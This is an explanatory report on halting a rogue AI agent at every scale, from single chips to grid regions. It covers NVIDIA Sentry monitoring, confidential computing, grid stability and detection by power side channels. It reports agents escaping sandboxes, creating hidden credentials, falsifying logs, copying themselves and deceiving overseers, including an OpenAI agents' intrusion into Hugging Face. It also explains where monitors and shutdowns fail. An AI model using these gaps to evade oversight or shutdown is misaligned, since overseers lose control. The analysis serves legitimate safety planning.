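Several of these stops rely on the host (a server's main processor and operating system), which the agent may have compromised. In September 2026, NVIDIA announced Sentry, a product for that situation. AI companies had recently reported agents breaking out of their test environments. In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) attributed the breakouts to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions.

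Sentry is software that runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a separate processor, with its own protected software, that handles a server's network and storage traffic. In *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, NVIDIA (2026) explains that the agent cannot reach this processor and that Sentry keeps working even when the host cannot be trusted.

The agent itself runs under OpenShell, open-source software that puts each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with access only to the files, websites and credentials that a written policy allows. In NVIDIA's standard design, the agent's program runs in this sandbox on an ordinary processor, and the model that makes its decisions runs on accelerators. BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model, and Sentry monitors the agent from there in three ways:

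- A component called DOCA Tower decrypts the messages between agent and model and compares them with the policy.
- Another, DOCA Argus, reads selected parts of the server's memory and looks for signs of trouble, such as an unapproved program starting.
- Specialized AI models classify the agent's messages to catch behavior that drifts away from its task.

Sentry is designed to isolate an agent in its execution environment, which may be a container (a packaged program with its own files) or a very small virtual machine. NVIDIA (2026) reports in its account of OpenShell that CoreWeave, a cloud company, found that a single rack could support over 11,000 agent environments at once. Unplugging the rack to stop one agent would stop all the others too.

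It is less clear that Sentry halts any computing. Gibson (2026), in *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*, writes that it "quarantines and stops" an agent that tries to leave its software boundary. But the powers NVIDIA lists for the security software Sentry builds on are blocking network traffic, refusing access to stored files and preventing unapproved programs from starting. None of these halts a job already running on an accelerator, so "stops" most likely means that the agent can no longer reach its model, tools or data.

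This works almost as well as a halt for an agent that depends on a model running elsewhere, because the agent's program can't get new decisions, although it may finish carrying out old ones. Sentry could therefore remove one agent from a model service while the accelerators keep serving everyone else.

It might do less against the software firm's agent. If the agent's program and its model run on the same server, their messages may never pass through the network card. Cutting the server off would then leave the model running. The same problem can arise in a larger system. WWT, a technology integrator, notes that all Ethernet traffic between racks crosses a BlueField-4, but accelerators inside one rack may have separate links. Cutting the rack's outside connections might not stop a model that fits within it.

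BlueField also gives providers more control over bare servers, where they have no hypervisor. In NVIDIA's BlueField Astra design, one DPU manages both the server's connection to the outside and the network that joins accelerators in different servers. Tenants can use the second network but cannot reach its management functions. NVIDIA says that in a setting called Zero Trust Mode, the DPU appears to the host as only a standard network card. The provider could therefore disconnect a rented server even if its tenant had full control of everything else on it. This control belongs to the provider, unlike the kill switches that NVIDIA opposes.

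The monitoring could also help with other stops. According to NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation*, Argus can show which workloads and processes are using which physical or virtual GPU. An operator who had identified a suspicious process could then find the GPU it is using. Argus works only on servers with a BlueField-3 or a later model.

NVIDIA promises a response within milliseconds once Sentry has detected a threat. Detection is fairly simple when an agent tries to open a forbidden file, but if an agent does harm using access its policy allows, only the behavioral checks might catch it. Those checks can miss a dangerous agent, or raise a false alarm and cut off a legitimate one just as quickly. Despite its headline, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) reasonably describes the system as a safety net and not a universal off switch.

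NVIDIA says OpenShell is already available and does not require BlueField. Sentry's status is less clear. NVIDIA's BlueField product page describes Sentry in the present tense but gives no release date. NVIDIA expected BlueField-4 to reach early availability during 2026 as part of its Vera Rubin systems, and expected partners to offer related storage machines in the second half of that year. An emergency planner should not assume that data centers already have Sentry.

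### When the provider cannot see inside

Sentry works by reading a customer's messages and memory, which confidential computing is designed to prevent the provider from doing. The main processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain, and recent NVIDIA accelerators extend this protection to the data and models they hold. Before sending anything secret, the customer can demand attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what software it has started. NVIDIA describes this as protection from "insider and infrastructure threats".

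Customers have good reasons to want this. A hospital can process patients' scans on rented machines without exposing the scans to the cloud company's staff, and an AI company can run its model in someone else's building with less fear that the model will be stolen. The technology is also spreading to agents. Red Hat, a software company, offers a preview of confidential containers that use NVIDIA's technology, partly to protect agents when another agent on the system has been compromised.

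A provider can still halt a job protected by confidential computing. It controls the power, and its hypervisor can stop running a virtual machine whose memory it cannot read. But the provider loses much of the information it would use to decide which job to halt. Suppose 20 customers each rent one confidential virtual machine, and one of the machines is running a dangerous agent. The provider can still see who pays for each machine, how much computing it uses and which internet addresses it contacts. If a victim reports the attacker's address, those records may be enough to find the agent.

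If the agent hides its address by working through other computers, the provider cannot inspect the 20 machines to find it. Halting one at random has a 5% chance of stopping the agent. Halting all 20 is certain to stop it, if it has no copies elsewhere, but also cuts off 19 legitimate customers. The hardware still lets the provider halt a single machine, but encryption makes this much less useful because it hides which machine to halt.

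Batching customers' requests inside a confidential virtual machine makes the choice worse. The model company's software can tell its customers apart and drop one, but the cloud provider has access only to the encrypted machine as a whole. If the model company does not respond, or if the agent has taken over its software, the provider's narrowest reliable stop is to shut down that machine for every customer using it.

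Encryption may also make a monitor such as Argus ineffective, because software on the DPU cannot learn much from memory that it can read only in encrypted form. Similarly, Tower can inspect messages only if the customer's system lets it decrypt them. A customer could agree to such monitoring, but would give up some of the secrecy it was paying for.

Attestation offers a partial solution. A provider could ask each customer for proof of what software it had started, and exempt those running approved programs from the halt. This could work well for a hospital with one fixed program that reads scans. It would work badly for agents, because the same program and model can do bookkeeping for one customer and break into computers for another, depending on the instructions they receive after starting. Attestation usually does not cover those instructions.

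### Two customers that Microsoft cut off

Cloud companies have cut off single customers for legal and policy reasons. Two Microsoft cases from 2025 show what an account-level stop can do, though neither involved a runaway AI system.

In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defense ministry. The stop covered only some of the customer's services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the disabled services remained available to other customers.

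Microsoft made this choice without reading the unit's stored files, which its privacy commitments protect. Its investigators relied on the company's own business records, including evidence of how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. A provider would have similar evidence about a confidential virtual machine. But the decision came seven weeks after the first report, and *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of that report. The move did not undermine Microsoft's aim, which was to end its own involvement. In an emergency, however, an agent with the same warning could leave before the stop took effect.

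The other case went much faster. On July 18, 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended services to Nayara four days later. Employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts, and Nayara said it had lost access to its own data despite having paid for its licenses. The company, which has about 8% of India's refining capacity, turned to an Indian email provider and took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by July 30.

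Microsoft cut off one company and left its other customers connected, but the effects inside that company were broad. A cloud account may include email, files and logins along with computing power. If a provider suspended the software firm's whole account to halt one agent, it could also lock out the engineers who know how the agent works and block access to the records they need to trace it. Suspending the agent's credentials and servers while leaving staff email alone would avoid much of that damage.

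### The smallest stop under each arrangement

The table covers cases where the operator knows which customer or program to stop. Its last column gives the effect of stopping a whole chip instead.

| Sharing arrangement | Smallest unit an operator can stop | Who else that stop hits | Who else a whole-chip stop hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer rents whole servers | One program if the customer acts; usually one server if the provider acts | No other tenant, though a server stop ends the customer's other work there | No other tenant |
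| Isolated partitions on one chip | One partition | No one in the other partitions | Users of up to six other partitions |
| Time-sharing | One program | Usually no one | Everyone taking turns on the chip |
| Programs running together under Multi-Process Service | One program | Possibly the other programs, if the operator kills it abruptly | Everyone using the chip |
| Batched requests to one model server | One customer's requests, through the service's software | No one | Everyone in the batch, including those on linked chips |
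| Batched service inside a confidential virtual machine | One customer's requests if the model company acts; the whole virtual machine if the cloud provider acts | No one if the model company acts; everyone using that machine if the provider acts | Everyone using that copy of the model |

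## Stopping a cluster, a data center or a region

An operator who cannot find the dangerous job, or does not trust the software that would stop it, has to stop something larger, such as part of a cluster, a building or a whole region.

### When part of a cluster stops

A large training run proceeds in short steps. In each step, every accelerator uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's parameters should change, and then all of them exchange results over the cluster's network before starting the next step. If one server drops out, the exchange cannot finish and the others wait. After a time limit, often several minutes, the software ends the job. The scheduler then swaps in a spare server and restarts the job from its last checkpoint.

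Suppose a training run uses 2,000 servers, with 16,000 accelerators, and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. If one server stops at a random moment, the whole cluster loses an average of 15 minutes of work, or 4,000 accelerator-hours, plus the time it takes to restart. Developers plan for this because hardware breaks often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

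Stopping one server therefore pauses a training run but does not end it. To end it, someone has to cancel the job, halt enough servers to use up the spares, or cut the cluster off from the storage that holds its checkpoints. Even then, each checkpoint is a full copy of the model as it was when the checkpoint was saved. Anyone who obtains one and has enough chips can resume training elsewhere.

Newer hardware also makes it harder to stop only a few accelerators. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 of them in one rack, on 18 trays of four, with links so fast that software can treat the rack as a single large accelerator. The trays share the rack's power supplies and liquid coolant. A technician can still switch off one tray, but if a model's parameters are spread over the whole rack, doing so stops that copy of the model on the other 68 accelerators too.

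On an NVL72, the 32 accelerators that run the agent in the hypothetical data center would fill eight trays. If the operator could switch off those trays separately, the rack's other 40 accelerators might keep running, provided that no other job also ran on those trays. If the operator had to cut the rack's power or coolant, all 72 would stop.

### Traffic that moves to another site

A load balancer, the software that redirects requests when one copy of a model fails, can also work between sites. When a site goes offline, the load balancer sends that site's traffic to other sites, usually within a minute or so and without human approval.

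When some sites stop, the remaining ones may not have enough spare capacity to take over their work. If *n* equal sites each run at a fraction *u* of their capacity and *k* of them stop, each remaining site needs *u* × *n*/(*n* − *k*) of its capacity to handle the full load. Three sites at 60% can lose one and run at 90%. At 70%, the two remaining sites would need 105%, so requests would arrive faster than the machines could answer them. Customers' programs often respond to a delay by sending the same request again, which makes the overload worse. Halting one site can therefore degrade service at sites that were meant to keep running normally, unless the provider turns some requests away or answers them with a smaller model.

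If an agent calls a commercial model instead of running its own copy, its requests will move to other sites along with other customers' requests when a site shuts down. To prevent this, the provider would first have to block the customer's account or withdraw the model at every site, and if it can do that, it may not need to shut down the site. Shutting down a site makes more sense against an agent that runs its own model there, as the firm's agent does, and has no copy elsewhere.

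Cloud providers divide a region into zones, groups of buildings with separate power and cooling, so that a customer can run its service in two or three zones and keep it running if one fails. Many customers are therefore prepared for the halt of a single building, but a regional halt stops the service and its backup together, and only customers with a second region ready can continue.

### Shutting down a building

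In an orderly shutdown, the operator stops accepting new jobs, has running jobs save their work, and then shuts down the servers, the storage they write to, and finally the cooling and network. This protects data and equipment, but it can take from several minutes to hours, and an agent that notices the preparations can use the time to copy itself out. Cutting the building's outside connections first would prevent that.

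An emergency power-off is much faster. A button or switch disconnects the equipment from the grid, the batteries and the generators at once. Builders install it for use in fires and electrocutions, and it usually covers one hall or building. Some newer data centers have none, partly because accidental presses have caused many outages.

Cutting the grid supply from outside, by contrast, leaves the computers running without a break, because data centers have backup power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the continent's power grids, describes three backup designs in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. In two of them, an uninterruptible power supply instantly switches the computers to batteries until a diesel generator starts. One uses large units of 2 to 5 megawatts, and the other puts a small unit of 3 or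 4 kilowatts in each rack. In the third, a heavy spinning flywheel supplies power while the engine starts. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel, often a day or two without a delivery.

An authority that wants to stop the building's accelerators by cutting power must therefore shut off the generators and batteries as well as the grid connection. This normally requires the operator's cooperation or people on the site.

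A full power cut stops the accelerators and everything else in the building, which usually includes storage systems, ordinary servers that run websites and databases, and the switches and routers that connect these machines. Some buildings also house exchange points where internet carriers pass traffic to one another, so a power cut there can affect people who have no equipment in the building. If the operator stopped only the hospital's accelerators, the hospital's radiologists would lose the software that helps them read scans but could still open scans stored in the building. A full power cut would also stop them from opening those scans.

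An abrupt stop does further damage. Servers lose whatever is in their memory, including training work since the last checkpoint. Most databases keep a log they can use to repair half-finished changes, but checking and repairing large storage systems can take hours. A few old disks and power supplies typically fail to restart. An NVL72 gives off roughly 120 kilowatts of heat, so if the coolant pumps stop while the chips are still working, the chips have to slow down or shut off very quickly to avoid overheating. Investigators may also lose evidence, because the agent's memory could have held passwords it had stolen or the addresses of its other copies.

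Operators have to restart services in the right order, with storage before databases and login systems before the programs that rely on them. An emergency power-off that takes a second can easily require a day of recovery.

### Why cutting power comes last

In their October 2026 Brown University white paper, Colgan and colleagues set out a six-step ladder and give a reason why each step might fail.

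| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or no one is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
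| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Many companies have to act, one missed path is enough to escape by, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

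Agents have already shown signs of defeating the first two. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents in testing may have been able to avoid monitoring, and that some have obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

They place disconnection from the grid last, as the least precise and most disruptive response. The utility can only cut off the whole site, and the disruption depends on the backup power. If the generators start, the hospital's and the bank's systems keep running with little or no interruption, and so does the agent. If the generators fail or run out of fuel, the agent stops, along with every other customer's systems in the building. Facility-level shutdown can be just as broad, but the operator can save data first and leave some halls running.

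Colgan and colleagues expect the sixth rung to matter only when the others have failed. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the agent may have turned the firm's own credentials and monitoring against it, or officials may not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. A capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so several are more likely to occur together than if they were independent.

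The paper mainly considers a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. It concludes that the realistic way to force a shutdown in that case is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop". A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime, as Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work on any agent that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order.

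They also point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Grid operators have documented three large events of this kind in Virginia, in July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026. In the first, the data centers' own equipment switched them to backup after a fault on a power line, and the utility did not disconnect anyone. The batteries and generators would respond in much the same way if a government ordered the utility to cut the data centers' power.

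Some future sites will not depend on the utility. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. Halting one would require shutting down its power plant or cutting off its fuel.

### What a sudden halt does to the grid

A power grid stores very little energy, so generators have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. When a large customer disappears, the surplus energy makes the generators spin faster, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second). Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause more customers and power plants to disconnect.

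The first of the Virginia events showed how quickly data centers can do this. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches tried several times to restore the line, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage nearby fell to 25–40% of normal.

NERC learned from the data centers' owners that many sites count such dips and, if three occur within about a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at once and did not return for hours. The total loss reached about 1,500 megawatts. In *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, Bauer (2025) counts roughly 60 data center connections among the losses, ranging from 2 to 85 megawatts. The problem arose because many sites with similar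 settings reacted to the same fault, not because of any single site.

Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107% of its standard level, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither rise threatened the grid, but NERC was concerned because engineers had planned for the sudden loss of power plants, not for a loss of demand this large.

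In September 2025 NERC sent the industry an alert with recommended practices, and the replies showed that most companies had no adequate procedures for these risks. In January 2026 it published another review, of similar behavior by cryptocurrency mines. In May it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which lists seven "essential actions". Under these, grid planners should find out how fast each data center's demand can rise and fall, study what would happen if several dropped out together, and set up direct contact with the people who run them. Companies had to report on their progress, but NERC could not penalize them for not taking the actions.

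A much larger loss followed on July 22, 2026. After a connection failed on another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, about 2,970 megawatts of data center demand moved to backup power. The resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave the grid about a minute later. Total demand on the grid that PJM operates across much of the eastern United States fell by roughly 3,800 megawatts, PJM's largest event of this kind. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

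Binding rules are now being prepared. On July 16, six days before that event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of 2026. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM filed separate proposals in November. NERC's draft covered sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). PJM's proposal would require data centers to "ride through" brief disturbances, staying connected instead of switching to backup power. Texas has had such a rule since August 2026.

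Ride-through rules govern how a site reacts to a fault on the grid, so they would do little to soften a halt in which the operator deliberately removes the demand. Limits on how fast a site may reduce its demand would be more useful, but PJM has yet to develop them.

### Halting several large sites at once

The hypothetical building's accelerators draw about 10 megawatts. PJM was supplying almost 100,000 megawatts when the July 2026 event began, so its operators would hardly notice if that building stopped. An order to halt accelerators causes problems for the grid when it covers many sites or a few enormous ones.

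Texas has the clearest limit, because it runs a separate and smaller grid. Its operator, ERCOT, found that a sudden loss of more than 3,200 megawatts of demand could make the grid's frequency unstable. That is about 2.5 million H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, or slightly less than three campuses of 1,100 megawatts. In *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), ERCOT identified four groups of large customers that could each cause a bigger loss if they used all their approved capacity and a fault knocked them offline together. All four were still below the threshold in June.

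Halting the data centers in a single northern Virginia county could set a record. Loudoun County's data centers have a maximum demand of about 4,250 megawatts, more than the whole July event, according to figures that Dominion Energy, the local utility, presented alongside Wharton. Halting every large computing site on PJM's grid would remove around 10,000 megawatts.

The past events allow a rough estimate of the effect. In 2024, frequency rose by about 0.03 hertz for each 1,000 megawatts of load lost, and in 2026 by about 0.02. If it kept rising in proportion, a loss of 10,000 megawatts would push it to between 60.2 and 60.3 hertz. Generators in the eastern grid are supposed to stay connected up to 60.5 hertz. But the proportion might not hold, because generators already at minimum load can't reduce their output any further, as POWER magazine points out.

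Rising voltage is probably the greater danger. Voltage rises most where demand has dropped, and in July 2026 the first loss of demand caused a second within about a minute. A halt concentrated in one county could do the same on a larger scale, and could spread to data centers the order didn't cover.

How the halt works makes little difference to the grid. An emergency power-off or a switch to generators removes a site's demand at once. Accelerators that merely stop computing also draw far less power, even though the building stays connected. If a licensing scheme had every chip's license expire at the same moment, the sudden drop in demand could cause a grid emergency, so regulators would need to stagger the expiry dates.

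A staged halt gives grid operators time to reduce generation and adjust voltage between steps. In July 2026, PJM absorbed a loss of about 3,800 megawatts of demand in nine minutes, or roughly 420 a minute. Ten steps of 1,000 megawatts, three minutes apart, would stay below that average rate and complete a 10,000-megawatt halt in 27 minutes. No one has tested such a schedule, and operators would want smaller steps in areas where data centers are close together. They would also need a warning before the first step, because these losses happen within seconds and leave little or no time to react, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

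An agent that can copy itself in two minutes could do so many times during those 27 minutes. An authority could first halt the sites most likely to hold the agent and disconnect the rest from the internet until it can halt them too. But accelerators that stop receiving requests go idle and also use less power, which limits how much disconnecting them helps.

A better answer is to stop the computation at once and let the power fall slowly. A feature of NVIDIA's GB300 racks could help, because it keeps the chips drawing power for a short time after a job ends and then reduces it gradually. NVIDIA built it to smooth the power demand of ordinary training runs, and it lasts for much less time than a staged halt of a whole region would need.

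Restarting needs the same care. NERC warns in its review of the 2024 event that large sites can cause trouble if they reconnect without control, and that how fast demand returns matters as much as how fast generators start up. Sites would have to reconnect in steps, so the halt would last longer than the emergency for some customers.

### An existing power to curtail single sites

A Texas law lets grid authorities make a large data center stop using grid power. Governor Greg Abbott signed the law, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025, and it is meant to protect other customers when electricity runs short. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* gives ERCOT and the utilities three tools, with different thresholds.

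| Tool | Which sites | When |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory curtailment | Sites that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities | During firm load shed, when utilities deliberately black out customers because supply is short |
| An order to run backup generators or reduce demand | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts whose backup can carry at least half their demand | In an energy emergency, after ERCOT has used nearly all its other market tools |
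| Payment for reducing demand | Volunteers with a demand of at least 75 megawatts | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |

The first tool applies based on voltage and connection date, not the 75-megawatt threshold. The state's utility commission may lower the threshold for the second tool, but its March 2026 draft rule keeps it at 75 megawatts, according to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. That is enough power for about 58,000 accelerators at 1.3 kilowatts each. The invented building has 8,000, so it is far too small for the second and third tools. The first would cover it only if it were new and took its power directly from high-voltage transmission lines.

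The compulsory tool is the most relevant to an AI emergency. Utilities must have a procedure for curtailing each covered site, and any equipment the procedure requires must be in place before the site connects. This removes one source of delay in carrying out an order, because the utility will already know which switch to use and whom to call.

But the law does not authorize anyone to use the switch against a dangerous AI system. The first two tools are for electricity shortages, and the third depends on volunteers. The compulsory rule does not cover sites that connected before 2026 unless a later expansion brings them under the second tool. The law also aims to free up electricity, not to stop computers. A site that receives the second kind of order can choose to run its generators, and the compulsory rule does not require a site to shut down its machines once it has left the grid.

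During a winter storm in early 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright similarly used federal emergency powers to let PJM, ERCOT and the utility Duke Energy tell data centers to turn on their backup generators, as Fortune reported in *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026). That left more electricity for homes while the data centers kept running, so the same order in an AI emergency would leave the agent running too.

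## Locating the dangerous workload and choosing how much to halt

Operators can stop anything from one program to a whole region, but a narrow stop is useful only if they know where to apply it. The narrowest halt with 90% coverage is the smallest group of units whose probabilities of holding the dangerous copy add up to 90%. Suppose the agent in the invented data center had only one copy, which was equally likely to be on any server staff hadn't ruled out. If staff knew only that it was on one of the building's 1,000 servers, they would have to halt 900 to reach 90% coverage. If they knew it was on one of the software firm's 40 servers, halting 36 would be enough. If they knew which server it was on, they could halt just that one.

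### Provider records and chip locations

The cloud provider's records are the easiest place to start. To bill customers and detect fraud, providers already log which accelerators each customer rents, for how many hours, and how much power and bandwidth they use. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as deployable now. The scheduler also logs which job ran on which machine and when, so the provider in the invented case could probably list the software firm's 40 servers within minutes.

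Each provider's records cover only its own machines, so they leave out computers that companies own and run themselves. Nobody routinely combines the records of different providers, so an agent that rents a few servers from each of five providers would look like five small customers. Stricter identity checks on customers would help, but Ansari points out that a customer can still split its work among several providers or countries.

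Records also show which account is in use, but not who is using it. In the scenario Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent creates extra credentials under its operator's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also gives the operator falsified logs that show nothing wrong. If the software firm's agent stole a bank employee's login and started a copy of itself on the bank's servers, the provider's records would show an ordinary bank job. Investigators therefore need logs that the agent cannot edit, such as those from the hypervisor or the network switches.

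Location tracking shows where a chip is but not what it is running, so it is more useful for finding undeclared sites than for dealing with accelerators in a known building. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centers, but they give location tracking built into the hardware their lowest readiness grade. O'Gara and colleagues discuss having chips report which other accelerators they are connected to. This could expose a large training run on thousands of linked chips, but not an agent on four servers, and it would need tamper-resistant hardware.

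### Network traffic

An agent that breaks into other companies' computers has to exchange data with them, and the internet address on that traffic may lead back to its server. Barnett and colleagues use this example to show how a rogue system could be tracked down. If the system has spread to only a few data centers, finding them may be easy. If many copies are running on personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), they think the search could be "effectively impossible". Even a single copy can send its traffic through other people's computers, so the victim sees only the address of the last computer in the chain.

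Encryption hides the content of traffic but not the size and timing of its packets. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten language models and trained a classifier to tell which model was answering. It averaged 97.7% accuracy across the models. A similar classifier identified the kind of task a team of agents was working on with up to 90.7% accuracy.

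Those figures come from a closed test, in which every exchange involved one of the ten models and the classifier had learned from labeled examples of each. It would label a modified model missing from those examples as the known model it most resembled. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on their computers, lists further limits of this approach. The investigator needs equipment on the traffic's path and a separate classifier for each agent and provider. The result is a probability and does not identify the process or user responsible, so on a shared machine the operator may still not know whom to stop.

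### Power use and other physical signs

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. In a large training run, power rises and falls with each step, about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at irregular times. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two using readings from inside the chip, its power cable and the building's electricity meter.

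*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. It separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU, but wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. If four servers in a building with 1,000 were running hidden training, the classifier would also flag about 30 servers doing other work. When the researchers disguised the training, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%.

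A customer who rents a machine usually cannot alter these readings, but anyone who controls the server's system software, including an agent that has taken over the server, can falsify them or replay old ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current GPUs give outsiders few readings they can trust, and tests timing and memory measurements as a substitute.

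An external sensor doesn't rely on the server's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their most effective disguise mixed small training updates into ordinary inference, which cut detection to between 48% and 88%. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during each update raised detection to at least 98%. However, someone has to install the probes, and the authority would probably need continuous on-site monitoring.

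A meter on the whole building would be easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one that takes at least two readings a second and found that it detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result. The study provides false-alarm rates, which Ansari wrote in April 2026 were missing from published studies of this kind of detection. But these rates come from simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm of power use can set off the detector.

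All of this suits a treaty inspector, who wants to know whether a site is secretly training a model. It is much less useful against the software firm's agent, which, like the hospital's dictation service, runs inference on a finished model. A classifier could rule out servers that were training or idle, but it could not tell the agent's inference from anyone else's.

A method that comes closer compares each chip's current with recordings of the work its operator has declared, and flags anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this method on one H200. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. On a hospital server that runs the same scan-reading program every day, such a monitor might notice an undeclared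 program. But the hidden work in this test was training, and an agent's inference could closely resemble that of a declared language model.

The monitor also depends on clean recordings. When Kimpson left a declared activity out of them, the alarm sounded almost constantly, which an operator would notice. The monitor could miss hidden training if the recordings themselves contained training. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of threshold recordings stopped it from detecting one kind of hidden training at all. An agent already running when staff made the recordings could also become part of what the monitor treats as normal.

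A normal power reading cannot show that a server is free of hidden work either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much extra computing an NVIDIA A100 could hide from a perfect power meter. In the worst case, hidden work could reach 116% of the machine's declared capacity, because it can use a faster number format. A schedule run on real chips hid at least 41%. With the strictest extra checks, including re-running the declared work under known conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to about 6%.

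### Tracing OpenAI's agents from the victim's side

Victims can sometimes supply information that the provider's monitoring misses. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents had been breaking into Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI noticed. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 9 | The agents begin the intrusion |
| July 13 | The intrusion ends |
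| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert about other unusual activity starts OpenAI's investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| July 23 | By this date, OpenAI has shut down all work involving the main model's family |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference of that model and its derivatives |
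| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down another checkpoint from the same family |

The agents first acted at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and last acted at 14:14 on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team cut their network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the website noze. OpenAI's alert came ten days after the first action, and finding the link took another day, by which time the intrusion had been over for a week. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed warning signs weeks before the breach.

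Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system for sorting security alerts first detected the intrusion, and that AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This analysis showed what the attacker had done but not where it was running. OpenAI's staff made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the attacking agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the evidence, so an authority tracing an agent would need a quick way to bring victims and providers together.

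Investigators may need accelerators for this work too. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the processing of much of the attack data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an openly available model on its own machines. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. A halt broad enough to stop the investigators' chips could slow the search for the agent.

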